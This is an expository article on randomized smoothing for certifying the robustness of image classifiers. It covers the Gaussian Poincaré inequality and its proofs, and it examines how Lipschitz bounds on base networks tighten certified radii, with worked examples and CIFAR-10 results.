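# The Gaussian Poincaré inequality and variance-based robustness bounds for smoothed classifiers

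## Smoothed classifiers and how their robustness is certified

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers, mostly of images, whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs a neural network on each copy, and returns the class with the highest average output. One can use those averages to compute a distance within which no change to the input alters the answer. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a result from probability theory, bounds how much a function's value varies under Gaussian noise in terms of how steep the function is. Some researchers have combined the two to argue that a network meant for smoothing should vary slowly with its input.

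Networks that classify images accurately often misclassify them after changes too small for a person to notice. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ such that the network classifies the input x correctly but puts x + δ in another class. The size of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Training on such perturbations makes a network harder to attack, but even if every attack tried so far fails, an untried one may succeed.

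*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a radius, computable for the given model and input, within which the predicted class stays constant. A certificate shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as the paper points out. A network that is confidently wrong at x gives the same wrong class to inputs near x. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

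### A certificate from the margin and the Lipschitz constant

The oldest kind of certificate does not use noise. The base classifier, which is the network before smoothing, gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin at x is the difference between the two highest scores. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so moving the input by a distance ‖δ‖ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖.

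Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combined the two as follows. Suppose that a perturbation δ lowers the top score by a and raises a rival's by b. The margin over that rival shrinks by a + b. But a and b are two coordinates of a single vector whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that constraint the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at L‖δ‖/√2 each, which makes the total loss at most √2·L‖δ‖. The same limit holds for every rival, so the prediction cannot change as long as

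‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

Neither the margin nor L is informative alone, because multiplying every score by ten makes both ten times larger and leaves the radius unchanged.

L is hard to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers takes little computation and gives a valid upper bound, but usually a very pessimistic one. On an ordinarily trained convolutional network, Tsuzuku and colleagues' bound was about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could find by searching. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that fooled the network had length 0.97. When they trained the same architecture with a loss that rewards a large margin relative to L, the median certified radius rose to 1.02. So the method can work, but only for networks trained for it. It fails for the standard attention layers in transformer networks because, as Brau and colleagues explain,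 these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier. Fix a noise level σ and draw ε from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every input coordinate, independently. The base classifier assigns x + ε to one class or another, depending on the draw. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class is most probable. Write p1 for the probability of that class and p2 for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the radius

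R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(a) is the share of the area under the bell curve that lies to the left of a. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a share and gives the corresponding position. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. About 90% lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. As p1 approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(p1) grows without limit.

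Because probabilities sum to one, p2 is at most 1 − p1. Replacing p2 with 1 − p1 gives a simpler and never larger radius, σΦ⁻¹(p1), which requires only one probability. For σ = 0.5 and p1 = 0.9, this radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the runner-up has only 0.05 of the remaining 0.1 probability, the full formula gives 0.73. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.64 could change a single pixel by about 163 of 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by about 16 levels each.

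The difference matters most when no class has a majority. With p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.2, the full formula still gives a radius of about 0.15, while the simpler one gives no positive radius. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect on images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. As the noise level rose, the class probabilities moved toward uniform, and at σ = 0.6 the simpler radius had dropped to zero while the full one was still positive.

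The proof for two classes shows where Φ comes from. Suppose we know only that the base classifier picks the top class with probability p1 around x. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all classifiers that fit this description, the one that loses the most probability when the input moves by δ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability for the top class at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p1). In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 noise standard deviations, just enough to reduce 90% to 50%. Since the base classifier could be this flat one, nobody can prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone, although a particular network may be robust further out.

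The theorem applies to any base network, without requiring a known L or a particular architecture, but it doesn't guarantee a useful radius. For a fixed p1 the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise obscures more of the image and lowers p1. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. To certify more than a small share of images at radius 3, they needed σ = 1, which gave 12% certified accuracy and 44% ordinary accuracy. They also trained their networks on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may not classify noisy ones consistently. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certified accuracy still falls sharply when the base network has had no such training.

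### How fast a smoothed score can change

A second derivation of the radius is closer to the margin argument. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) considered any function h of the input with values between 0 and 1, and its average over Gaussian noise, ĥ(x) = E[h(x + ε)]. They proved two facts about ĥ.

First, ĥ has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, about 0.8/σ, however steep h is and even if h jumps. The values of ĥ at two nearby points are averages of h over largely overlapping noise distributions, so they cannot differ by much.

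The second, stronger fact is that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The slope this allows for ĥ is largest where ĥ = 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as ĥ approaches 0 or 1, so an average near either extreme can change only slowly at first. Cohen and colleagues' radius follows from this bound. Under a perturbation δ, Φ⁻¹ of the top class's average falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and Φ⁻¹ of any rival's average rises by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The two can meet only if 2‖δ‖/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2), which rearranges to the formula above.

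Applying the same reasoning to the first fact gives a much weaker certificate. In the running example, with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 instead of 0.64. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius cannot exceed about 0.63σ.

Both facts imply that the smoothed classifier varies slowly, and neither depends on the Lipschitz constant of the base network. Anyone arguing for slowly varying base networks therefore has to show a gain beyond what smoothing alone provides.

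### Estimating the averages from noisy copies

For a neural network, p1 has no formula. It is an integral over a space with one dimension per pixel value, about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so in practice one estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure first runs the base network on 100 noisy copies of the input to estimate the top class. It then runs the network on 100,000 fresh noisy copies, counts how many the network assigns to that class, and uses the count to compute a high-confidence lower bound on p1. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound); otherwise it abstains.

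The failure probability α is the chance that the noise samples are so favorable that the returned certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.001. It is not the fraction of perturbations inside the radius that succeed, because none succeeds if the lower bound is valid. If the bound is invalid, the certified radius may be too large.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even when all n copies land in the same class, the best available lower bound on p1 is α^(1/n), which caps the radius at about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000. Sampling is slow as well. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds per image for ImageNet. Seven years later, Lin and colleagues report that a tight bound still typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 network evaluations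 per input.

How precisely a given number of noisy copies estimates the average depends on the variance of the outputs, which is different from the variance of the noise. The user chooses the noise variance σ², which is the same for every input. The output variance is the variance of one base output when the input is fixed and only the noise changes, so it depends on the network, the input and the class. If the output is 1 (a vote for the class) with probability p and 0 otherwise, the output variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and at most 0.25.

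The output variance need not change with the noise level. It is always zero for a network whose output is constant, and it is 0.25 for a network with a flat decision boundary through x, however small the noise. The average output over n noisy copies of x has a standard deviation of √(output variance / n), which is 0.003 for p = 0.9 and 10,000 copies.

### Votes, softmax and sparsemax

A smoothed classifier can average class probabilities as well as votes. The base network produces raw scores, and an output map turns them into nonnegative numbers that sum to one. Hardmax gives the top class 1 and all others 0, which is a single vote. Softmax, the usual choice in neural networks, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so every class gets a positive probability. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced sparsemax, which returns the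 probability vector closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining values sum to one.

| Output map | Output for class i with scores z | Result for scores (2, 1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | 1 if zᵢ is the highest score, otherwise 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Softmax | exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | (0.57, 0.35, 0.08) |
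| Sparsemax | max(zᵢ − τ, 0), here with τ = 1.25 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |

If we divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax or sparsemax, lowering the temperature brings the output closer to that of hardmax. Sparsemax matches hardmax at a positive temperature, 0.5 in this example, while softmax only approaches it as the temperature goes to zero.

Salman and colleagues' second fact applies to any output between 0 and 1, so it covers all three maps. The radius formula still holds, with p1 and p2 now the two highest averaged outputs. But a certificate for one map's smoothed classifier does not apply to another's, because each map defines a different classifier and these can predict different classes. Suppose that class A beats class B by 0.55 to 0.45 on 60% of the noisy copies and loses by 0.05 to 0.95 on the rest. A wins the vote, but B has the higher average probability,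 0.65 against 0.35.

The maps also differ in output variance. Suppose that noise makes the scores of two classes vary slightly and symmetrically around a tie. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities close to one half, with very little variance. Hardmax turns them into 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives the largest variance possible for an output between 0 and 1. The average is one half in both cases, so the certified radius is zero in both. Cohen and colleagues' formula contains p1, p2 and σ, but no term for output variance. Delattre and colleagues nonetheless cite the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which relates output variance to the steepness of the base network, as a reason to keep that network's Lipschitz constant low.

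## The inequality between output variance and gradient

Delattre and colleagues apply the Gaussian Poincaré inequality to one class at a time. Fix an input x with d coordinates, and let h be the base network's probability for one class. Write Z = x + ε for a noisy copy of x, so that the output variance is Var h(Z). For any continuously differentiable h,

Var h(Z) ≤ σ² · E‖∇h(Z)‖².

The gradient ∇h is the vector of partial derivatives of h, and its length ‖∇h‖ is the slope of h in the steepest direction. The right-hand side averages the square of this slope over the noisy copies, so it depends on how steep h is at those copies, which may differ from how steep it is at x.

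If h has Lipschitz constant L, its slope is at most L everywhere, and the inequality gives the corollary

Var h(Z) ≤ σ²L².

With σ = 0.25 and L = 0.4, for example, the output variance is at most 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1.

Image networks often violate the differentiability condition. Many apply max(0, t) between layers, which has a kink at zero, and sparsemax also has kinks. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that an approximation argument extends the inequality to all Lipschitz functions. One can average h over a small amount of extra Gaussian noise, which removes the kinks without making h steeper. One can then apply the inequality to this smoothed function and let the extra noise shrink to zero.

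Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the class probability, after the output map is applied. Neither softmax nor sparsemax increases the distance between two score vectors, so if the raw scores are L-Lipschitz, the probabilities are too. With a temperature T, the bound on the probabilities' constant becomes L/T.

A function that changes slowly should vary little under noise, but the simplest argument for this gives a much weaker bound than the corollary, which therefore needs its own proof. Take two independent noisy copies Z and Z′ of the input. The variance of h(Z) is half the mean of (h(Z) − h(Z′))², and the Lipschitz condition limits |h(Z) − h(Z′)| to L‖Z − Z′‖. The mean of ‖Z − Z′‖² is 2dσ², because each of the d coordinates contributes 2σ². Therefore Var h(Z) ≤ dσ²L², which is weaker than the corollary by a factor of d, or about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

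### The proof in one dimension

We first prove the inequality in one dimension, where it states that Var g(X) ≤ E[g′(X)²] for a standard Gaussian variable X. Other noise levels follow by rescaling. If g(X) = h(x + σX), then g′(X) = σh′(x + σX), and squaring this derivative gives the factor σ².

The proof writes g as a sum of Hermite polynomials. *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) defines these as the polynomials Heₖ of degree k, with leading coefficient 1, for which E[Heⱼ(X)Heₖ(X)] is zero when j ≠ k and k! when j = k. The first four are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. Dividing Heₖ by √(k!) gives a polynomial φₖ whose mean square is 1. *Learning Polynomials of Few Relevant Dimensions* (2020) collects the facts that the proof needs:

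- Every function g with a finite mean square is a sum c₀φ₀ + c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, with coefficients cₖ = E[g(X)φₖ(X)].
- The derivative of φₖ is √k · φₖ₋₁.
- Multiplying by x gives x·φₖ = √(k+1) · φₖ₊₁ + √k · φₖ₋₁.

Since φ₀ = 1, the coefficient c₀ is the mean of g(X). The φₖ are orthogonal and have mean square 1, so the mean square of the rest of the sum is the sum of the squared coefficients:

Var g(X) = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …

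The derivative g′ has an expansion of the same kind, and its coefficients follow from integration by parts. For a standard Gaussian, E[g′(X)ψ(X)] = E[g(X)(Xψ(X) − ψ′(X))] for any polynomial ψ. Take ψ = φₖ₋₁. By the multiplication rule, Xψ is √k · φₖ + √(k−1) · φₖ₋₂, and by the derivative rule ψ′ is √(k−1) · φₖ₋₂. The φₖ₋₂ terms cancel and leave √k · φₖ. The coefficient of φₖ₋₁ in g′ is therefore √k · cₖ, and

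E[g′(X)²] = c₁² + 2c₂² + 3c₃² + …

Each term in the expansion of the mean squared slope is at least as large as the matching term in the variance, which proves the inequality. For g(x) = x², the expansion is 1 + √2 · φ₂, so the variance is 2 and the mean squared slope is 4. The bound is twice the variance because all of this function's variation has degree two.

*Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* proves the one-dimensional case without Hermite polynomials. Let S be the total of n fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, divided by √n. For large n, S is close to a standard Gaussian. Turning over one coin moves S by 2/√n and so changes g(S) by about 2g′(S)/√n. The variance due to that coin alone is a quarter of the squared change, or about g′(S)²/n. Summing over all n coins gives about g′(S)², and the error vanishes as n grows. Adding the variances in this way needs justification, and the same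 step extends the inequality from one coordinate to many.

### Adding up the coordinates

The Efron–Stein inequality holds for any function of independent random inputs, Gaussian or not. Write Varᵢ h for the variance of h when only coordinate i is random and the others stay fixed. Then

Var h(Z) ≤ E[Var₁ h] + E[Var₂ h] + … + E[Var_d h].

Two coordinates are enough to see why. Let E₁h be the average of h over the first coordinate, which leaves a function of the second, and split the deviation of h from its mean:

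h − E h = (h − E₁h) + (E₁h − E h).

The second bracket does not depend on the first coordinate, and the first bracket averages to zero over that coordinate. Their product therefore has mean zero, and Var h is the sum of their mean squares. The mean square of the first bracket, h − E₁h, is E[Var₁ h]. The second bracket, E₁h − E h, is the average of h − E₂h over the first coordinate. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the mean square of this bracket is at most E[Var₂ h]. The same reasoning applies with d coordinates, where there are d brackets, each averaging out one more coordinate than the last.

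With all coordinates but one fixed, h is a function of one Gaussian variable, so the one-dimensional inequality bounds Varᵢ h by σ² times the mean square of ∂h/∂zᵢ. The squared partial derivatives add up to ‖∇h‖², so these bounds sum to σ²E‖∇h(Z)‖² over all coordinates.

No factor d appears because the squared norm of the gradient already sums over every coordinate. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its squared partial derivatives sum to at most L², however many coordinates it has, so it cannot have slope L in more than one coordinate at once. The argument from two noisy copies picks up the factor d because it treats the whole displacement as if it pointed along the gradient. The noise vector has a typical length of σ√d, but its component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only σ.

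If the noise level differs between coordinates, σ² becomes the largest of the coordinate variances, not their sum. *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* proves this for any independent coordinates that each satisfy an inequality of this form.

### Why equality requires an affine function

In one dimension the two sides differ by c₂² + 2c₃² + 3c₄² + …, which is zero only if every coefficient beyond c₁ is zero, so that the function is affine (a constant plus a multiple of x). In d dimensions the expansion uses products of Hermite polynomials, one factor per coordinate. The squared coefficient of a product of total degree m is counted once in the variance and m times in the gradient term, so equality again holds exactly for affine functions h(z) = a·z + b, for which both sides equal σ²‖a‖².

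The function h(z) = z₁z₂ is affine in each coordinate separately but is not affine. At x = 0, its variance is σ⁴, while the gradient bound is 2σ⁴. The one-dimensional inequality holds with equality in both coordinates, so the factor of two comes entirely from the Efron–Stein step. Each coordinate's effect depends on the value of the other, and the Efron–Stein sum counts this shared variation twice.

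*Stability of Gaussian Poincaré inequalities and Heisenberg Uncertainty Principle with monimial weights* (2025) measures how much the inequality loses when h is not affine. For noise level σ, its result is

σ²E‖∇h(Z)‖² − Var h(Z) ≥ (σ²/2) · E‖∇h(Z) − E∇h(Z)‖².

The right-hand side is half of σ² times the variance of the gradient, which is zero only if the gradient is the same everywhere. The inequality also follows from the expansion, because a product of degree m ≥ 2 contributes m − 1 to the gap and m to the variance of the gradient, and m − 1 is at least m/2. A slope that is the same at all noisy copies therefore counts in full toward the output variance, while variation in the slope counts at most half. The expansion also shows that the output variance is at least σ² times the squared gradient of the smoothed function.

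Equality holds only for affine functions. A nonconstant affine function is unbounded, so it cannot be a class probability, which lies between 0 and 1. The output variance of any nonconstant class probability is therefore strictly smaller than the gradient bound.

### Nash, Chernoff and Chen

Nash (1958) proved the inequality in *Continuity of Solutions of Parabolic and Elliptic Equations*, where he needed it to show that the solutions of certain diffusion equations are continuous. These equations describe, for example, heat spreading through a material that conducts unevenly. He proved the inequality by expanding a function of n variables in products of Hermite polynomials. He weighted the functions by exp(−|ξ|²), a Gaussian with variance 1/2 in each coordinate, so his version has a factor of 1/2 in place of the σ² above.

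Chernoff (1981), in *A Note on an Inequality Involving the Normal Distribution*, proved the one-dimensional case by Hermite expansion and showed that equality holds only for linear functions. He was studying a variation of the isoperimetric problem, which classically asks what shape encloses the most area within a given perimeter. Chen (1982), in *An inequality for the multivariate normal distribution*, used a different argument to extend Chernoff's result to several dimensions, although Nash's version had already covered the multidimensional case. Delattre and colleagues take their statement of the inequality from a 2013 textbook on concentration inequalities by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart.

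### A sine wave under noise

How close the bounds come to the true variance depends on how much h bends over the range of the noise. Take one coordinate, x = 0 and h(z) = sin(kz), where a larger k means a faster wave. The mean of h(Z) is zero by symmetry. Since sin²(kz) = (1 − cos(2kz))/2, and the mean of cos(2kZ) is e^(−2k²σ²), the three quantities are

- output variance: (1 − e^(−2k²σ²))/2
- gradient bound, σ²E[h′(Z)²]: k²σ²(1 + e^(−2k²σ²))/2
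- Lipschitz bound, σ²L² with L = k: k²σ².

All three depend only on the product kσ.

| kσ | Output variance | Gradient bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.201 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 |

At kσ = 0.1, one full wave is about 63 noise standard deviations long. The noise covers only a short, nearly straight piece of it, so the variance and the gradient bound differ by only about 0.003%. At kσ = 2, a full wave is only about three standard deviations long. The noise reaches both crests and troughs, and the variance has almost reached its limit of one half. Increasing k can barely raise the variance further, but both bounds keep growing with the square of k.

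The size of the gap depends on the Hermite expansion of h. The gradient bound divided by the variance equals the average degree of the Hermite polynomials in the expansion, weighted by how much variance each contributes. For the sine, this average is 1.3 at kσ = 1 and about 4 at kσ = 2.

The choice of x matters too. If kσ stays at 0.1 but x is at the top of a crest, where the wave is flat, the output variance drops to 0.00005 and the gradient bound to 0.0001, while the Lipschitz bound stays at 0.01. The gradient bound is too large by a factor of two because the top of a crest is nearly a parabola. The Lipschitz bound is too large by a factor of 200 because it uses the steepest slope of the whole wave, and the noise hardly ever reaches a place that steep.

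### Scores between 0 and 1

A class probability cannot vary without limit, whatever the network. If h lies between 0 and 1, then h² ≤ h, so its variance is at most m(1 − m), where m is the mean of h(Z). That is the variance of a vote with the same mean, and it never exceeds 1/4. The Lipschitz bound therefore adds information only if σ²L² is below 1/4, that is, if

σL < 1/2.

This requires L < 2 at σ = 0.25, L < 1 at σ = 0.5 and L < 0.5 at σ = 1. A probability that satisfies this condition can rise from 0 to 1 only over a distance of more than two noise standard deviations.

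Well below the threshold, the bound can be nearly exact. Suppose the probability is 1/2 at x, rises linearly with slope L to 1 on one side, and falls at the same rate to 0 on the other. At σL = 0.1, it doesn't reach 0 or 1 until five standard deviations from x, so its variance is almost exactly the bound of 0.01. At σL = 1/2, its variance is 0.13, about half the bound of 0.25.

For confident predictions, the Lipschitz bound helps only if L is even smaller. At m = 0.9, the variance is at most 0.09 whatever L is, so the Lipschitz bound improves on this only if σL is below 0.3. At m = 0.99, σL must be below about 0.1.

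These conditions refer to the true L, but in practice one has only an estimate. Delattre and colleagues point out that computing L exactly is NP-hard for common networks. They also acknowledge that the bound can overestimate the variance. The variance bound uses the square of L, so it would be 1,600 times too large if L were overestimated by a factor of 40, the gap that Tsuzuku and colleagues found for their layer-by-layer bound.

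Delattre and colleagues also recommend lowering the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope over a limited region. The corollary can hold, even approximately, only if that region contains nearly all the noisy copies. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.25, the copies are about 97 away from x, whereas a typical certified radius at that noise level is below 1. A network can therefore be nearly flat within distance 1 of x and still have a large output variance.

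### Hard votes

The corollary gives no bound for the votes that Cohen and colleagues' procedure averages. A vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close and still differ by 1 in output. No finite L therefore exists.

The gradient version's failure is easier to overlook. The vote is constant away from the boundary, and a noisy copy lands exactly on an ordinary boundary with probability zero, so the gradient is zero at almost every noisy copy. The right-hand side would then give an output variance of zero, but a vote with a flat boundary through x has a variance of 0.25. Delattre and colleagues justify their use of the corollary by calling the outputs differentiable almost everywhere. That is sufficient if the outputs also have a finite Lipschitz constant, as softmax and sparsemax probabilities do when the scores have one, but not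 for hardmax. Chernoff's condition, absolute continuity, excludes jumps because it requires a function to equal the integral of its derivative.

The smooth ramp h(z) = Φ(z/s) approximates the jump. It rises from 0 to 1 over a width of a few s and approaches a hard vote as s shrinks. With x = 0 and s = σ, the variance is 0.083, the gradient bound is 0.092 and the Lipschitz bound is 0.16. With s = σ/10, the three values are 0.23, 1.1 and 16. As s approaches 0, the variance approaches 0.25 and both bounds grow without limit.

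A bound on the variance of the votes must involve the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant of the raw scores, because multiplying every score by 0.001 makes that constant a thousand times smaller without changing any vote. Suppose there are two classes and the margin of the first over the second, averaged over the noise, is M > 0. If the score vector has Lipschitz constant L, the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most √2·L, so the margin's variance is at most 2σ²L². By Chebyshev's inequality, the first class then loses on at most a fraction 2σ²L²/M² of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, L = 0.5 and M = 1, it loses on at most 12.5% of them, so the variance of the vote is at most 0.11. As with the margin certificate, rescaling the scores does not change this result.

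### Low variance in steep functions

The corollary proves that constraining the Lipschitz constant L lowers an upper limit on the output variance. Delattre and colleagues write that the constraint leads to a lower variance, which the corollary does not prove. A sufficiently small L guarantees a small variance, but the variance can also be small when L is large.

The Lipschitz bound can be loose when the steep part of a function lies where few noisy copies land. If the centre of the earlier ramp of width s = σ/10 is moved three standard deviations away from x, the bound is still 16, since the ramp is as steep as before. However, the probability is now close to zero for nearly all noisy copies, and its variance is below 0.0015. The gradient bound depends on where the ramp lies and drops to 0.013. The mean squared gradient is therefore a better guide than L to the output variance of a particular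 input, although, like the variance, it is an expectation over the noise and has to be estimated by sampling.

The gradient bound is still far larger than the variance when the probability has small, fast ripples. If the probability in one coordinate is 0.9 + 0.01·sin(1000z) and σ = 0.5, the slope reaches 10, so the Lipschitz bound is 25 and the gradient bound is 12.5. The variance is only 0.00005, because the output stays between 0.89 and 0.91. A probability that passes through one half at x and rises in a straight line of slope 0.1 has a Lipschitz constant a hundred times smaller, but its variance of 0.0025 is fifty times larger.

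## How a slowly varying base network changes the smoothed one

Besides limiting output variance, a low Lipschitz constant in the base network limits the slope of the smoothed function. The smaller that slope is, the further an input can move before a given margin runs out. Salman and colleagues' limit on the slope, √(2/π)/σ, holds for every base network. Averaging cannot make a function steeper, so if the base score has Lipschitz constant L, the smoothed score's constant is also at most L. Delattre and colleagues proved a bound lower than both.

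### Reflecting the noise

Let h be a score between 0 and r with Lipschitz constant L, and let ĥ(x) = E[h(x + ε)] be its average over Gaussian noise. A class probability has r = 1, but a later experiment uses r = 3. Choose a direction v of length 1, and let t = v·ε be the component of the noise along v. By Stein's lemma, which expresses the gradient of a Gaussian average without differentiating h, the slope of ĥ at x in direction v is

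E[t · h(x + ε)] / σ².

Now reflect each noise vector across the hyperplane perpendicular to v, which gives ε′ = ε − 2tv. The reflection reverses the sign of t and leaves the rest of the noise unchanged. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so ε′ has the same distribution as ε, and the slope also equals −E[t · h(x + ε′)] / σ². The average of the two expressions is

E[t · (h(x + ε) − h(x + ε′))] / (2σ²).

The points x + ε and x + ε′ are 2|t| apart, so their scores differ by at most 2L|t|. The scores also differ by at most r, because both lie between 0 and r. The slope is therefore at most

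E[|t| · min(r, 2L|t|)] / (2σ²).

This limit does not depend on x, v or the input dimension, because t is always a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

A clipped linear function attains the bound. It equals r/2 at x, rises with slope L in direction v until it reaches r, and falls at the same rate in the opposite direction until it reaches 0. Its values at any two mirror-image points differ by exactly min(r, 2L|t|), so every step above holds with equality.

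The slope of this function's average is also easy to compute, because it equals the average of the function's own slope. That slope is L on the ramp, which extends r/(2L) to either side of x, and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed slope is thus L times the probability that |t| is below r/(2L). Writing L(ĥ) for the Lipschitz constant of ĥ, the result is

L(ĥ) ≤ L · erf(r / (2√2 · Lσ)),

where erf(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies within √2·u of zero. No smaller bound can hold for all base scores with the same L and r, since the clipped linear function attains this one.

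If the ramp is much wider than σ, nearly all noisy copies land on it and the bound is close to L. If the ramp is much narrower than σ, the probability of landing on it is about its width, r/L, times the peak of the Gaussian density, 1/(σ√(2π)). The bound then approaches r/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4r/σ.

For r = 1, this second limit is half of Salman and colleagues' constant. Delattre and colleagues attribute the improvement to their assumption that the base network is Lipschitz, although the improvement does not depend on the value of L. The reflection argument gives the same limit without that assumption, because the scores at two mirror-image points never differ by more than r, even for a hard vote, and the mean of |t| is σ√(2/π).

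### The noise level at which the combination helps most

The two limits are equal at

σ* = r / (L√(2π)).

At this noise level the bound is L · erf(√π/2), or about 0.79L, which is 21% below either limit. For a given margin, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the slope bound, so it grows by a little over 26%. The table gives the bounds at other noise levels, in units of r/σ.

| σL/r | Base constant alone | Smoothing alone | Combined | Reduction from the lower of the two |
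|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.399 | 0.100 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.399 | 0.198 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.399 | 0.271 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.315 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.357 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 0.383 | 4% |
| 2 | 2.000 | 0.399 | 0.395 | 1% |

Most of the gain occurs when σ is within a factor of two of σ*. For a class probability, this means L is near 1.6 at σ = 0.25, 0.8 at σ = 0.5 and 0.4 at σ = 1. Lowering L from 2r/σ to r/σ reduces the combined bound by only 3%.

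The variance argument works best at smaller values of σL. At σL = 0.1r, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the output variance by 0.01r², but smoothing doesn't improve on the base network's Lipschitz constant. At σL = 0.4r, where the combination helps most, the variance bound is 0.16r², not far below the r²/4 bound that holds for any score between 0 and r.

### Several classes at once

A certificate has to compare two classes, so Delattre and colleagues also bounded the slope of the whole vector of smoothed scores. They assumed that the base scores are nonnegative and sum to r. Two such vectors are at most r√2 apart, which is the distance between giving the whole total to one class and giving it to another. Replacing r with r√2 in the argument above gives

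L · erf(r / (2Lσ)).

The two limits are now L and r/(σ√π). They are equal at σ* = r/(L√π), where the reduction is again 21%.

Delattre and colleagues argue that the vector bound is also the best possible, using an example in which the first score rises from 0 to r√2 while the others stay at zero. This example breaks the assumption, because the first score exceeds r and the total is not constant.

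A two-class example attains the bound. Let the scores be r/2 + s and r/2 − s, where s is zero at x, changes with slope L/√2 along v, and stays constant once it reaches r/2 or −r/2. When s changes by a, the score vector moves by √2·a, so its Lipschitz constant is L. s reaches its limits at distance r/(√2·L) on either side of x. The smoothed vector's slope at x is L times the probability that |t| is below that distance, which equals L · erf(r/(2Lσ)). The example extends to more classes by setting the remaining scores to zero.

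### A test on a 5-Lipschitz network

Delattre and colleagues tested the vector bound on CIFAR-10, using a network whose layers guarantee L = 5, trained on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4. They converted its scores with a version of sparsemax whose outputs are nonnegative and sum to r = 3, which is equivalent to ordinary sparsemax at temperature 3 with the outputs multiplied by 3. They smoothed with σ* = 3/(5√π), about 0.34, using 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001.

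All three certificates in the test divide a margin by √2 times a Lipschitz constant:

- The deterministic certificate uses the margin of the base network and its constant of 5.
- The smoothing certificate uses the margin of the averaged outputs and the limit r/(σ√π), which is also 5 at this noise level.
- The combined certificate uses the margin of the averaged outputs and the new bound, which is about 3.95.

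The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Certified radius | Deterministic | Smoothing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.00 | 47.90 | 52.56 |
| 0.19 | 33.57 | 31.99 | 46.17 |
| 0.25 | 27.18 | 28.17 | 39.09 |
| 0.28 | 24.59 | 27.86 | 35.08 |
| 0.42 | 13.65 | 6.42 | 21.90 |
| 0.50 | 9.15 | 0.00 | 13.53 |

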